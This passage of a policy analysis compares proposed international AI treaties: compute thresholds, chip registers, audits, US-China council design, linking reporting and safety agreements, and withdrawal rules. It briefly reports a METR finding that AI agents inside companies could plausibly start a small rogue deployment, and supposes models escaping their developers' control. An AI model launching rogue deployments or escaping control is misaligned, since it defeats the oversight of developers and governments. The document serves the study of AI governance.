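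That reasoning works less well for the middle threshold. On the drafters' assumptions, someone with 16 undeclared H100s could break the ban on further training of an existing model in about 73 days. The ban matters because many powerful models are already available for download. The drafters would let officials lower the chip limit to eight H100-equivalents, but that would only double the time.

The rules for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are stricter than the word "monitoring" suggests. Before such a run begins, the party must show officials all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. Officials can examine the unfinished model and pause the run during training, and test the result afterward.

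Evaluation therefore belongs to the middle tier, and ordinary frontier models would be illegal. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

### A council of two

The United States and China would initially form the executive council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register, develop verification methods and test models. The council would appoint the body's director-general for four years, and either power could veto its decisions. Both powers would receive all the information the body holds and would also use their own intelligence services to look for violations.

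Hostland would have no vote. It could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them, and any amendment would take effect once the two powers agreed on it. If a Hostland company wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, an American or Chinese inspector could stop it, even if American and Chinese companies sold competing products. In return, Hostland would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the council members would fund.

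The consensus rule also weakens enforcement. A party that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year in one country. But the council must approve each visit unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection at home. This is a serious flaw, because those two countries are the most capable of hiding a frontier project. Permanent monitoring at declared sites would reduce the danger but would not help with secret ones.

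The treaty would also let parties use sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force to stop the development of superintelligence. The council would review any use of force afterwards, but a power that had ordered an unjustified strike could presumably veto a ruling against itself. The drafters answer that states would defend themselves anyway and written conditions make abuse less likely.

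An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gave smaller states more influence. Its 15-member council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order a challenge inspection. If the agency did not respond within 30 days to a report of a planned run, the developer could go ahead.

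Hostland would have good reason to prefer that version, but the United States and China would not, because eight other members could send inspectors to their laboratories against their wishes. According to the later draft, the participation of both powers is essential, and a small council can change the rules faster. Under that draft, the council can also admit more members.

Abecassis, one of the later draft's four authors, compares the coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison depends on both governments seeing the same threat, and in November 2026 Trump was still describing AI as a race to win. A two-member council fits his preference for bilateral deals over global bodies, but nothing he has said suggests he would let a Chinese inspector veto an American training run.

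Taiwan would be a further difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would sit on the council. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Audits and the power to pause

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in 2024. The signatories, which would include at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, would judge when AI had reached that point.

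*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, adds audits that begin earlier, once a developer's model exceeds a compute threshold. The institutes, rather than the treaty, would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it as needed, perhaps adding other measures.

The proposals that Scholefield and her co-authors reviewed start regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A university laboratory might need an audit under the lowest threshold, but only large companies would under the highest. A government would have to ratify the treaty before it knew which of its developers the threshold would cover.

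The treaty would require three kinds of audit:

- Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with grey-box or white-box access. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set limit.
- Security auditors would check how well the developer protects the weights, source code and training data from thieves.
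- Governance auditors would examine the developer's risk procedures and emergency plans, and whether its staff really put safety first. The IAEA assesses this "safety culture" at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing employees.

Officially accredited private firms could perform the last two, which are well established in other dangerous industries and less likely to involve secret information.

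If the institutes are not convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, the states must ensure that its development stops. The institutes would therefore depend on governments to enforce their decisions. If the American institute objected to a model that the White House considered vital to winning the race, the treaty would work only if the White House accepted its own institute's decision.

Scholefield and her co-authors expect that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would need to recognise one another's results. They do not explain who would decide if the British institute distrusted an American approval. Institutes already disagree about what counts as a sound test, so this gap would probably cause trouble early. If China took part, it would also have to be settled which body represents it. In 2025 Scholefield's team found no official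 national institute there, only five organisations that together did similar work.

Scholefield and her co-authors propose a treaty that is stricter than the CIGI plan in one way. Protocol D reserves some of the riskiest development for a joint international laboratory, but they would not exempt such a laboratory from the audits. They would also like their treaty to cover military models.

### What a state owes below the thresholds

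Both treaties would impose duties on a country whose developers never carry out a large training run.

| Subject | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register and constant monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Reports of sales and purchases; inspections |
| Cloud customers | Verification of what the chips are doing | Identity checks and reports of compute used |
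| Small training runs | No report below 10²² FLOP | No audit |
| Research | Some subjects controlled or banned | No restriction |

Under MIRI's draft, officials would permanently monitor Hostland's data centre even if it only ran finished models for customers. Hostland would also need an agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish forbidden work, including work a professor did on a laptop.

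The conditional treaty would require much less. Hostland would have to make its cloud company identify customers and report their compute use to a "designated authority". If that authority were Hostland's own ministry, other governments might never see the figures. The treaty would also need a clause on exchanging the figures before this lower tier could serve as a baseline agreement.

As in any tiered treaty, Hostland would consent only once, but the consequences of staying out would depend on the proposal. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Scholefield and her co-authors prefer to encourage countries to join by offering trade advantages and a share of AI's benefits.

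### Can a fixed number stay meaningful?

MIRI's researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, they say they do not know how much compute would be dangerous, so they set the compute threshold for the ban low.

Better algorithms could defeat even a ban with a low compute threshold. The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ today, and 16 undeclared H100s could finish the smaller run within three weeks. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the compute needed sevenfold on its own.

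The draft addresses this in two ways. First, its technical body would test models from the monitored range to see what a given amount of compute can achieve, and the director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. Second, the draft would restrict research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

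The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and place auditors in risky organisations. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach unnoticed. If FLOP thresholds need a research ban to remain useful, the treaty also depends on verifying that ban, which is much harder than verifying chips.

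One reader of the MIRI post thought superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours of work for a single H100. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing it. The figure is speculation, but it shows that MIRI's caution has limits, because a ban can only be as low as inspectors can enforce.

In their treaty, Scholefield and her co-authors use the compute threshold only to select models for an audit. If it is set somewhat too low, developers lose time and money, but their models are not outlawed. They also find the alternatives worse as a first filter, because officials can monitor compute more easily than a model's size, there is no standard measure of data quality, and capabilities are hard to predict.

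Their treaty depends more heavily on the quality of the tests. The British institute has warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If developers must still convince an institute that the risk is acceptable, the share of frontier models it blocks could range from almost none to almost all, depending on how strict it is.

Both treaties also cover models less thoroughly after training. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought it was not obvious that simply running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited. Companies have since trained more capable models, and METR found in 2026 that agents inside several companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. A treaty signed now would ban larger successors but would still have to provide for monitoring what those agents do.

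### The drafters expected several agreements

MIRI put its rules in one text for illustration and expected governments to divide them among several agreements. The draft's example is nuclear arms control, where one treaty created the IAEA in 1956, the NPT followed in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals in the START treaty of 1991. Almost every country joined the NPT, but START had only two parties at first.

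Governments could divide MIRI's draft along the same lines, with a chip register open to all and a separate agreement on training between the United States and China. But the nuclear sequence took 35 years, and MIRI's researchers fear there will not be that much time with AI. The draft's earlier version, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, advised against smaller first steps because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand".

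The later draft nevertheless describes a gradual route, which it calls hypothetical and does not recommend. The United States and China would first track chips and research at home and make limited declarations. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres but not weights or algorithms. They would also announce major training runs in advance, and other countries could volunteer similar figures. They would negotiate the ban and the monitoring only after these steps.

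Even the stricter proposal thus has a route that begins with something close to a baseline agreement. That route also includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials, which the two governments have begun to build with their incident channel.

MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss could create the political will for more. The July attack on Hugging Face was alarming enough to count as a near miss, but the two governments have announced no limits on training since.

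## Would separate agreements make effective cooperation more likely?

The gradual route in MIRI's draft starts with chip declarations and ends with the ban on large training runs. The argument for putting such steps into separate agreements assumes that reporting compute burdens a state less than opening its companies' models to evaluators, that more states will therefore accept a duty to report than a duty to test, and that reporting, once begun, gives governments the trust and data they need for a later safety agreement. None of these assumptions holds for every state, and the first is especially doubtful for China.

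### For whom is reporting the cheaper duty?

For the United States, providing model access is probably riskier than reporting compute. Leaked weights would give a rival the model itself, whereas nobody can copy a model from a report of the chips used to train it. Many large American data centres are also already visible in public data.

The reverse is true for Hostland. It has no frontier developer, so a duty to admit evaluators would require little more than a law and a small office. A compute report, however, would reveal how many chips its defence ministry rents and perhaps who its cloud customers are. Many governments are in Hostland's position and might sign a testing treaty more readily than a reporting one. But their signatures would add little, because they have almost no models to test.

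China would find both duties burdensome. A register naming chip users would expose its rentals abroad, and even a national total would help Washington judge how well US export controls are working. Information about a data centre would also stay useful for longer than a model's secrets, because data centres stay in place for many years while newer models replace older ones.

The US and China began their discussions with incidents and testing practices, which suggests that compute reporting may not be the easy first step. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions no exchange of compute figures in its account of Bessent's November speech. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research organisation, ranks the possible next steps in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly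 capable AI systems*. He considers incident communication the most feasible, followed by common evaluation methods and then rules on who may use the most capable models, such as identity checks. His list does not include compute reporting.

This is weaker evidence against the first premise than it may seem, because exchanging testing practices is far less sensitive than letting a foreigner use an unreleased model. So far the parties have avoided both of the demanding duties and started with something less demanding than either. The talks do suggest that a safety agreement could grow out of shared methods without a chip register coming first. Reddy thinks common methods could help governments agree on a threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and on what counts as a reportable incident.

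### Do treaties have to choose between many members and strong duties?

The second premise resembles a common claim about treaties. Political scientists call a treaty broad if it has many members and deep if it requires a lot of cooperation from them. Many believe that a broad treaty has to be shallow, because its duties must suit the least willing member. If that were true, adding frontier safety to a reporting treaty would either drive states away or weaken the safety duties until everyone could accept them.

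George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom concluded in 1998 that agreements that start with a few committed states and admit others later tend to become deeper than agreements that start large. Gilligan (2004) gives a simplified version of their reasoning in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* Eleven states share a body of water. They differ in how much pollution they want to allow, and the members of a treaty vote on one limit for all. If all eleven join, the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers can win a majority against any other. If only the five strictest join, the winning limit is the one that the third-strictest prefers, which is much lower.

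Gilligan points out that the result depends on the single limit. Many treaties set different limits for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gases. He therefore built a model in which each state can have its own limit. A state's utility in the model is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²

where xᵢ is the state's pollution, zᵢ is the amount it would choose for itself, and the sum covers the pollution of all the other states. Each state thus loses when it has to pollute less than it likes and when anyone else pollutes at all. One state proposes a limit for every state it invites. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and bargaining continues with a proposer chosen at random.

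In his example four states would each choose to pollute 1 unit and a fifth would choose 2. State 1 makes the proposal.

| | Pollution with no treaty | Treaty of all five | Treaty without state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| State 5 | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

State 5 gets a generous limit, but its membership leads states 2, 3 and 4 to cut more, from 0.33 to 0.11. They gain so much from state 5's reduction that they will still sign when the proposer asks more of them. Leaving out the worst polluter would raise total pollution by more than half.

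If AI treaties worked like this, a single treaty could have both many members and strong duties, and the second premise would give no reason for separation. Governments could use the five levels of model access to set different duties. Britain, for example, could give evaluators access to weights while another country allowed only queries. But Gilligan's formula has no term for falling behind a rival. In the model, state 5's looser limit affects state 1 only through the pollution it causes. An American government that admitted evaluators to its laboratories while China allowed only queries would object strongly to the difference, because Chinese developers would keep more of their secrets and might release their models sooner. The two governments would probably insist on equal duties, which would restore the trade-off between many members and strong duties.

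Gilligan accepts that the trade-off exists where members must share one policy. His example is the European monetary union, whose members all have the same money supply. European governments debated whether a "hard core" should go ahead first, and set conditions on deficits and inflation that might keep out less disciplined states. Compute reporting is different, because Hostland can declare 100,000 H100-equivalents and a neighbour 500, and neither has to change its computing. There is therefore less reason to fear that a large membership would weaken a reporting duty.

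State 5 is slightly better off outside the four-state treaty than inside the larger one, because it gets cleaner water without cutting its own pollution. It signs the larger treaty only because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty. Gilligan admits this rule is a limitation, since real treaties rarely need every relevant state, and he does not claim his model describes bargaining in general.

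Governments would be more tempted to stay out of a safety agreement than a reporting agreement. Members can withhold their compute reports from a country that files none, but they cannot withhold the benefits of a safer model. If evaluators in California find a flaw that would have let AI agents attack hospitals, hospitals in non-member countries are safer too. This is an argument for linking the duties, because if only states that accept testing may see the compute reports, a government that wants the reports has a reason to accept testing. Fully separate agreements would remove that reason.

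Depth is also hard to measure on one scale. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the dilemma too simple because depth has several aspects, such as how specific an agreement's duties are, and an agreement can be deep in some and shallow in others. A reporting agreement with exact definitions, deadlines and site visits might demand more of a government than a safety agreement that only asked it to "promote" evaluation. Anyone who claims that the baseline agreement would attract more states therefore has to say which version of it they mean.

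The number of members matters less than their share of what the agreement covers. The Montreal Protocol took effect with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption. A hundred states with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would together declare a million, fewer than the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers rent from abroad. A baseline agreement that attracted those hundred states but lost China would have many members but an enormous gap in coverage.

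A better argument for separation concerns the effort of negotiating. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that one agreement for everybody wastes incentives, because it offers the same terms to states with different compliance burdens. Bilateral agreements can fit each pair of states, but each one has to be negotiated. Fifty countries with large data centres would need 1,225 such agreements to exchange reports (50 × 49 ÷ 2), so a single text makes sense for reporting. The United States and China need only one between them. Frontier safety involves few leading developers, and governments' fears about it differ greatly, so a tailored agreement is worth the effort.

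### Would the first agreement help or delay the second?

Reports can build trust if other governments can check them against independent evidence. If China declared a compute total that matched American trade data and satellite images, American officials would have some reason to believe its next declaration. They would also discover any mismatch before accepting limits on their own developers. Honest reporting is still weak evidence of how a state would behave under a safety agreement, because the state would have much more to gain by cheating on that agreement.

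An initial agreement on compute reporting is more certain to provide useful data than to build trust. Evaluators need to know who can train a frontier model, and inspectors verifying compliance with a limit need to know where the chips are. But better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so if the second agreement takes many years, the register becomes a poorer guide to which models need testing.

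If governments sign a compute reporting agreement first, a safety agreement might take many years to follow. Ministers have limited time for AI, and after signing one treaty they can tell voters that they have acted. Officials who would have negotiated the safety agreement may spend the next few years on chip conversion rates and late reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention came 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, despite a promise to negotiate it. The Montreal Protocol, however, came only two and a half years after the Vienna Convention.

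Research on trade offers some support for negotiating in steps. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states differ too much in their preferences to cooperate deeply in an initial agreement, but expect this trade-off between breadth and depth to disappear in follow-up agreements. A reporting treaty could then be a shallow first agreement that leads to a deeper one. The comparison with trade is somewhat optimistic, though, because exporters profit from a trade deal and lobby for the next one, and no industry would profit so obviously from a second AI treaty.

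A model of environmental treaties is less encouraging. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds a trade-off between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and those that are broad, shallow and short-lived. In the model, a small coalition can also grow large over time. If AI agreements behaved similarly, a broad baseline agreement might lapse before states had built on it, and a small safety agreement might be the better starting point.

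Some invented numbers help to show how good the chances of a second agreement would have to be. Suppose safety duties are worth 5 and reporting is worth 1. A package of both has a 20% chance of success, and reporting alone has a 60% chance. The package is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on average. If r is the chance that a safety agreement follows a successful reporting agreement, the separate route is worth

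0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × r × 5 = 0.6 + 3r

This is more than 1.2 when r is above 20%. If the first agreement used up the political will and r fell to 10%, the package would be the better choice. If the first agreement built trust and r rose to 40%, separate agreements would be much better.

The result depends heavily on how easy it is to agree on reporting. If the chance of agreement on reporting alone were 25% instead of 60%, a safety agreement would have to follow 76% of the time for the separate route to be worthwhile. Doubts about the first premise are therefore also reasons to doubt the third, because a low chance of a later safety agreement is enough only if reporting alone is much easier to agree on than the package.

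The calculation assumes that the safety agreement must come after the reporting agreement. States could instead negotiate both at once, or start with safety. The frontier states would then not have to wait for fifty hosts to settle their definitions, but they would be negotiating on safety without the data that reporting was supposed to provide.

### Trading one duty for the other

Safety duties can make reporting harder to accept, but one state can also accept them in exchange for reporting by another. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. He found that adding an issue can create or enlarge what negotiation scholars call the "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. Adding an issue can also help a powerful party extract a one-sided gain.

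Suppose states A and B each sign an agreement only if it leaves that state better off than no agreement, which counts as zero. The figures in the table are invented, and the first in each pair is A's.

| Situation | Reporting | Safety | Both together | What A and B would sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants a different duty | +3, −1 | −1, +3 | +2, +2 | Only the package |
| Safety costs A a great deal | +2, +2 | −4, +1 | −2, +3 | Only reporting |
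| Safety costs A a little | +2, +2 | −1, +3 | +1, +5 | Either reporting alone or the package |

**Each state wants a different agreement.** Suppose most of state A's data centres are already publicly known, while state B's are poorly known. A would learn a lot from an exchange of reports, and B would mainly give away secrets. A also has the better AI developers, so B wants to know how dangerous their models are, but A would rather not admit evaluators. B would refuse a separate reporting agreement because it would end up worse off, even if only by 1 unit, and get nothing in return. A would refuse a separate safety agreement for the same reason. Separate negotiations would therefore produce neither agreement, although a package covering both would leave each state better off by 2 units.

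The package fails when A would lose a great deal from the safety duties. A might be a government that believes outside evaluators would delay its developers or leak their methods to B. It gains 2 from reporting and loses 4 from the safety duties, so it would refuse the package, and the reporting agreement would be lost as well. B would not benefit from paying A to accept. It would have to pay at least 2, which would leave it with no more than 1, while reporting alone would give it 2.

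**Safety duties make A slightly worse off.** The order of the negotiations matters most in this case. Both states gain from either arrangement, but A prefers reporting alone, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and B prefers the package, which gives it 5 instead of 2. If they sign the reporting agreement first, A has what it wants and no reason to accept safety duties. B could refuse to report until A accepts both. If A believes this threat, it should give in, because 1 is better than nothing. But A may doubt that B would give up the 2 it gets from reporting alone.

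B can still get the safety agreement later if it has something else to offer, such as chips, market access or a tariff concession. B gains 3 from the safety duties and A loses 1, so both would benefit if B gave A something worth between 1 and 3. If it were worth 2, each state would finish with 3. A country like Hostland might have nothing to offer except its compute report, so if it gave that away first, it would face the same problem as developing countries in the pandemic talks.

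Real governments do not know each other's payoffs and have reason to exaggerate their losses. A state that would lose 1 from testing may claim it would lose 4 so that others drop the subject or offer it more in return. The simple sums are also correct only if the duties are worth the same together as separately. If reports help evaluators choose which models to test, the package would probably be worth somewhat more than its parts.

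Large packages are also harder to negotiate. Sebenius warns that complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the effort of negotiating can spoil the expected gains. If a treaty may include or omit each of two duties, there are four possible combinations. With six duties, such as reporting, site visits, testing, security, incidents and limits, there are 64, and every government has to work out which it prefers. This favours linking a few duties that governments would clearly trade for each other, such as compute reports in return for test results, over putting everything in one treaty.

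### What is reporting worth if nothing follows?

Critics of a separate baseline agreement can object that it does not directly reduce any risk. A government could report every chip in the country on time while its developers trained a model that escaped their control. The agreement would not have required anyone to test that model, protect its weights or stop its training.

Supporters can answer that the register reduces risk indirectly. Governments would learn from it which countries have to join a safety agreement for the agreement to work. It might also calm a race by correcting mistaken fears, but only if the rivals had overestimated each other. Suppose American officials believed that China had three million H100-equivalents for training. If it actually had two million, an accurate report would weaken one reason to hurry, but if it had four million, the report would give them a reason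 to speed up.

The stronger part of the reply is therefore that a later agreement could use the register, but this depends on that agreement being reached. In the earlier calculation, if reporting alone has no value, the separate route needs a 33% chance of a later agreement to be justified, up from 20%. A critic who thinks reporting is worthless by itself could still support the separate route, but would need more confidence that a later agreement will follow.

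The ozone treaties are the obvious precedent for this reply, but their joint studies and deadline probably did more to bring about cooperation than the duty to share information. This suggests that a baseline agreement would need a planned use for the figures it collects, such as having a joint body compare large training runs with evaluation results.

### Which facts about states would settle it?

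The choice depends first on whether the countries with the most chips would gain from reporting alone. China's position is the least certain. It would learn more about American computing power, but much of that is already visible, and China would have to reveal how far American export controls have succeeded. If China would exchange confidential national totals without asking for anything else in return, the case for a separate baseline agreement would be much stronger. If it first demanded test results, warnings or looser chip controls, reporting would need to be part of a package, perhaps one covering trade as well as safety.

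The outcome also depends on how much a government with leading developers would lose from outside testing, and why. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times. That looks more like a loss of 4 than 1. But the loss depends on the kind of access testers get. If the American government mainly feared that model weights would leave the company, testing on the developer's own machines might reduce the loss enough to make a package possible. If it objected to any delay in releasing a model, moving the tests would not help.

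For hosts without frontier developers, the main question is what they would want in return for reporting. Some may report just to be seen as reliable buyers of chips. If others want benefits that only the frontier states can provide, such as help building their own evaluation institutes, separate agreements would require them to report and give them nothing in return, unless the reporting agreement included its own reward.

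These facts may favor different arrangements for different countries. The United States could lose heavily from safety duties, while Hostland could want test results before it reported anything. The United States would then reject a universal package, and Hostland would reject an agreement that covered only reporting. Both might accept a smaller exchange in which the United States shared warnings and selected test results but admitted no foreign evaluators. If China would lose from reporting and the United States would lose heavily from testing, neither a package nor separate agreements would help until one of the two countries had something else to offer.

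## What rules would connect the two agreements?

Separate agreements on compute reporting and frontier safety would still have to work together. If the drafters left a gap between them, a developer could avoid testing without anyone violating either agreement.

### Does joining one require joining the other?

The simplest rule comes from the ozone treaties, where a state must belong to the convention before it can join the protocol. A state could join the baseline agreement alone, but it would have to report its compute before joining the frontier safety agreement. Evaluators would then know where the chips are in every country whose developers they test.

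This rule could keep out a state that finds testing easier to accept than reporting, as China might. A softer rule would require members of the safety agreement to tell one another only about their largest training runs, and leave the full register to the baseline agreement. Evaluators would then have no good way to notice a run in an undeclared data centre. But a partial report from China would probably be more useful to them than a complete one from a country without frontier developers.

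If each agreement required membership of the other, the two would in effect become a single treaty again.

### What triggers the stricter duties?

A threshold in FLOP is the easiest link between the agreements, because the baseline reports already contain the figure. But both texts have to count operations the same way. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers converts to 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations on 16-bit numbers, so it could be above a threshold of 10²⁶ in one agreement and below it in the other. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoids this by using whichever count is higher.

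Someone also has to add up each customer's compute across companies and countries. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. A customer could avoid the warnings by dividing the work among several companies or countries. A body that received reports from all of them could calculate the customer's total, but only if the reports named the customer rather than giving just national totals of chips.

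### Who may see the reports?

The International Atomic Energy Agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. MIRI's draft also provides for confidentiality, but its technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. Hostland would have to let two much stronger countries see who rents its chips and would receive far less information in return.

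A graded system might attract more members. One possible division is:

| Information | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| National total of chips | The public |
| Location and capacity of each site | Parties to the baseline agreement |
| Size, date and developer of each large run | The baseline secretariat and the safety agreement's evaluators |
| Detailed test results | Parties to the safety agreement, within agreed limits |
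| Summaries of test results | Parties to both agreements |

The baseline agreement would have to authorise its secretariat to send run reports to the evaluators. Intelligence services often follow a "third party rule", which bars recipients from passing on information without the source's permission. If Hostland could invoke such a rule for each report, it could prevent the evaluators from learning about a run that should trigger a test. It would be safer for states to give this permission once, when they ratify.

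Much less information needs to go the other way. Under MIRI's draft, officials may learn which tests evaluators ran and receive a summary of the results, but they cannot access another party's model unless its owner agrees. The head of the technical body could release more if that seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

### Who updates the thresholds?

Governments may disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise with the size of their training runs. At the recent pace of a doubling every six months, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. But if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about threefold a year,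 which would lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵ over the same two years. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 144.

This disagreement has already begun over the European threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, while MIRI's draft proposes a much lower one. A treaty should therefore state the purpose of its threshold before specifying who may change it.

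Formal amendment would be too slow. States have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they have dealt with new problems in outer space through new treaties rather than amendments. MIRI's draft would hold a review conference every three years, but if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it has a procedure for technical changes that is easier than formal amendment. A committee could use such a procedure to decide how many H100s a new chip equals.

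Changing the safety threshold is less technical, since it determines whose developers must admit evaluators. The parties to the safety agreement should probably decide this themselves, without votes from states that would not have that duty. They could still let an official act immediately in an emergency, subject to their later approval, as in MIRI's draft.

### When would each agreement take effect?

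The baseline agreement could enter into force after a certain number of ratifications, but most of those might come from countries that host few chips. The Montreal Protocol also required its first members to represent two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. A similar condition for chips would be difficult to apply because the owners of many frontier chips are unknown. Governments would need a fairly complete register to know whether they had met the condition, but the register would not start until the agreement was in force.

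They could instead name the states that must ratify an agreement before it takes effect. For the safety agreement, those would probably be the United States and China, and either could then prevent it from taking effect. The baseline agreement should therefore have its own rule for taking effect, to avoid a delay like the one the unfinished annex has caused for the Pandemic Agreement.

The baseline agreement could preserve Hostland's bargaining power by requiring only national totals at first, and adding detailed site reports only when the frontier states started sharing test summaries. But the evaluators would wait longer for the details they need.

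### How could states relax the limits or leave?

Proposals to limit AI usually describe the restrictions in much more detail than how they would end. Finke assumed that NATO's members and China had agreed to cap training compute, and asked what should allow them to raise the cap. He found little help in earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. They mainly explain how one state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose, and none gives criteria for deciding that the danger has passed and the whole arrangement can end.

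Finke graded seven kinds of condition on four qualities. Accuracy, which he considers most important, means that the condition reflects whether the risk has really fallen. He ranks preserving sovereignty next, followed by verifiability and successful precedent. The table lists five of the seven kinds.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
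| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events let a state leave | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Society is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with high accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it.

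This plan lets governments act before they know exactly what would make AI safe. Its weakness is the deadline, because a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke concedes that developers who expected a fixed limit to expire could prepare in advance for rapid growth. The cap would also have become much weaker by then. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the same limit five years later would match one that needs 243 times as much compute today.

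He would also let a state withdraw on **four months' notice** if extraordinary events justified it. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest schedule for a planned gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the fastest builder had finished.

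Four months is fairly short notice. Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed notice periods in 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit*, and four months is at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes two ways withdrawal clauses may encourage states to join. A state knows it can leave if circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from others leaving suddenly. Finke's proposal does more to let states leave than to protect them when others do.

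MIRI's draft puts much more weight on protecting the other states. It requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. This would make withdrawal much less dangerous for everyone else, but it would also deter states from joining, and a powerful state that wanted to leave might refuse to give up its chips.

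Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the general law of treaties, a state could still leave with every party's consent, or if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. In rare cases, it could invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not recognise North Korea's departure, which suggests how bitter disputes over withdrawal can become even when a treaty has a withdrawal clause.

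Finke's deadline and short notice period suit limits on training better than they suit a register. Reporting does not stop a state from responding to a rival, so the baseline agreement could be permanent and require a year's notice to withdraw. If a state gave notice under both agreements on the same day, its safety duties would end after four months, but it would have to keep reporting for another eight. The other parties would have a good chance of learning about a large run that it started as soon as the limits ended.

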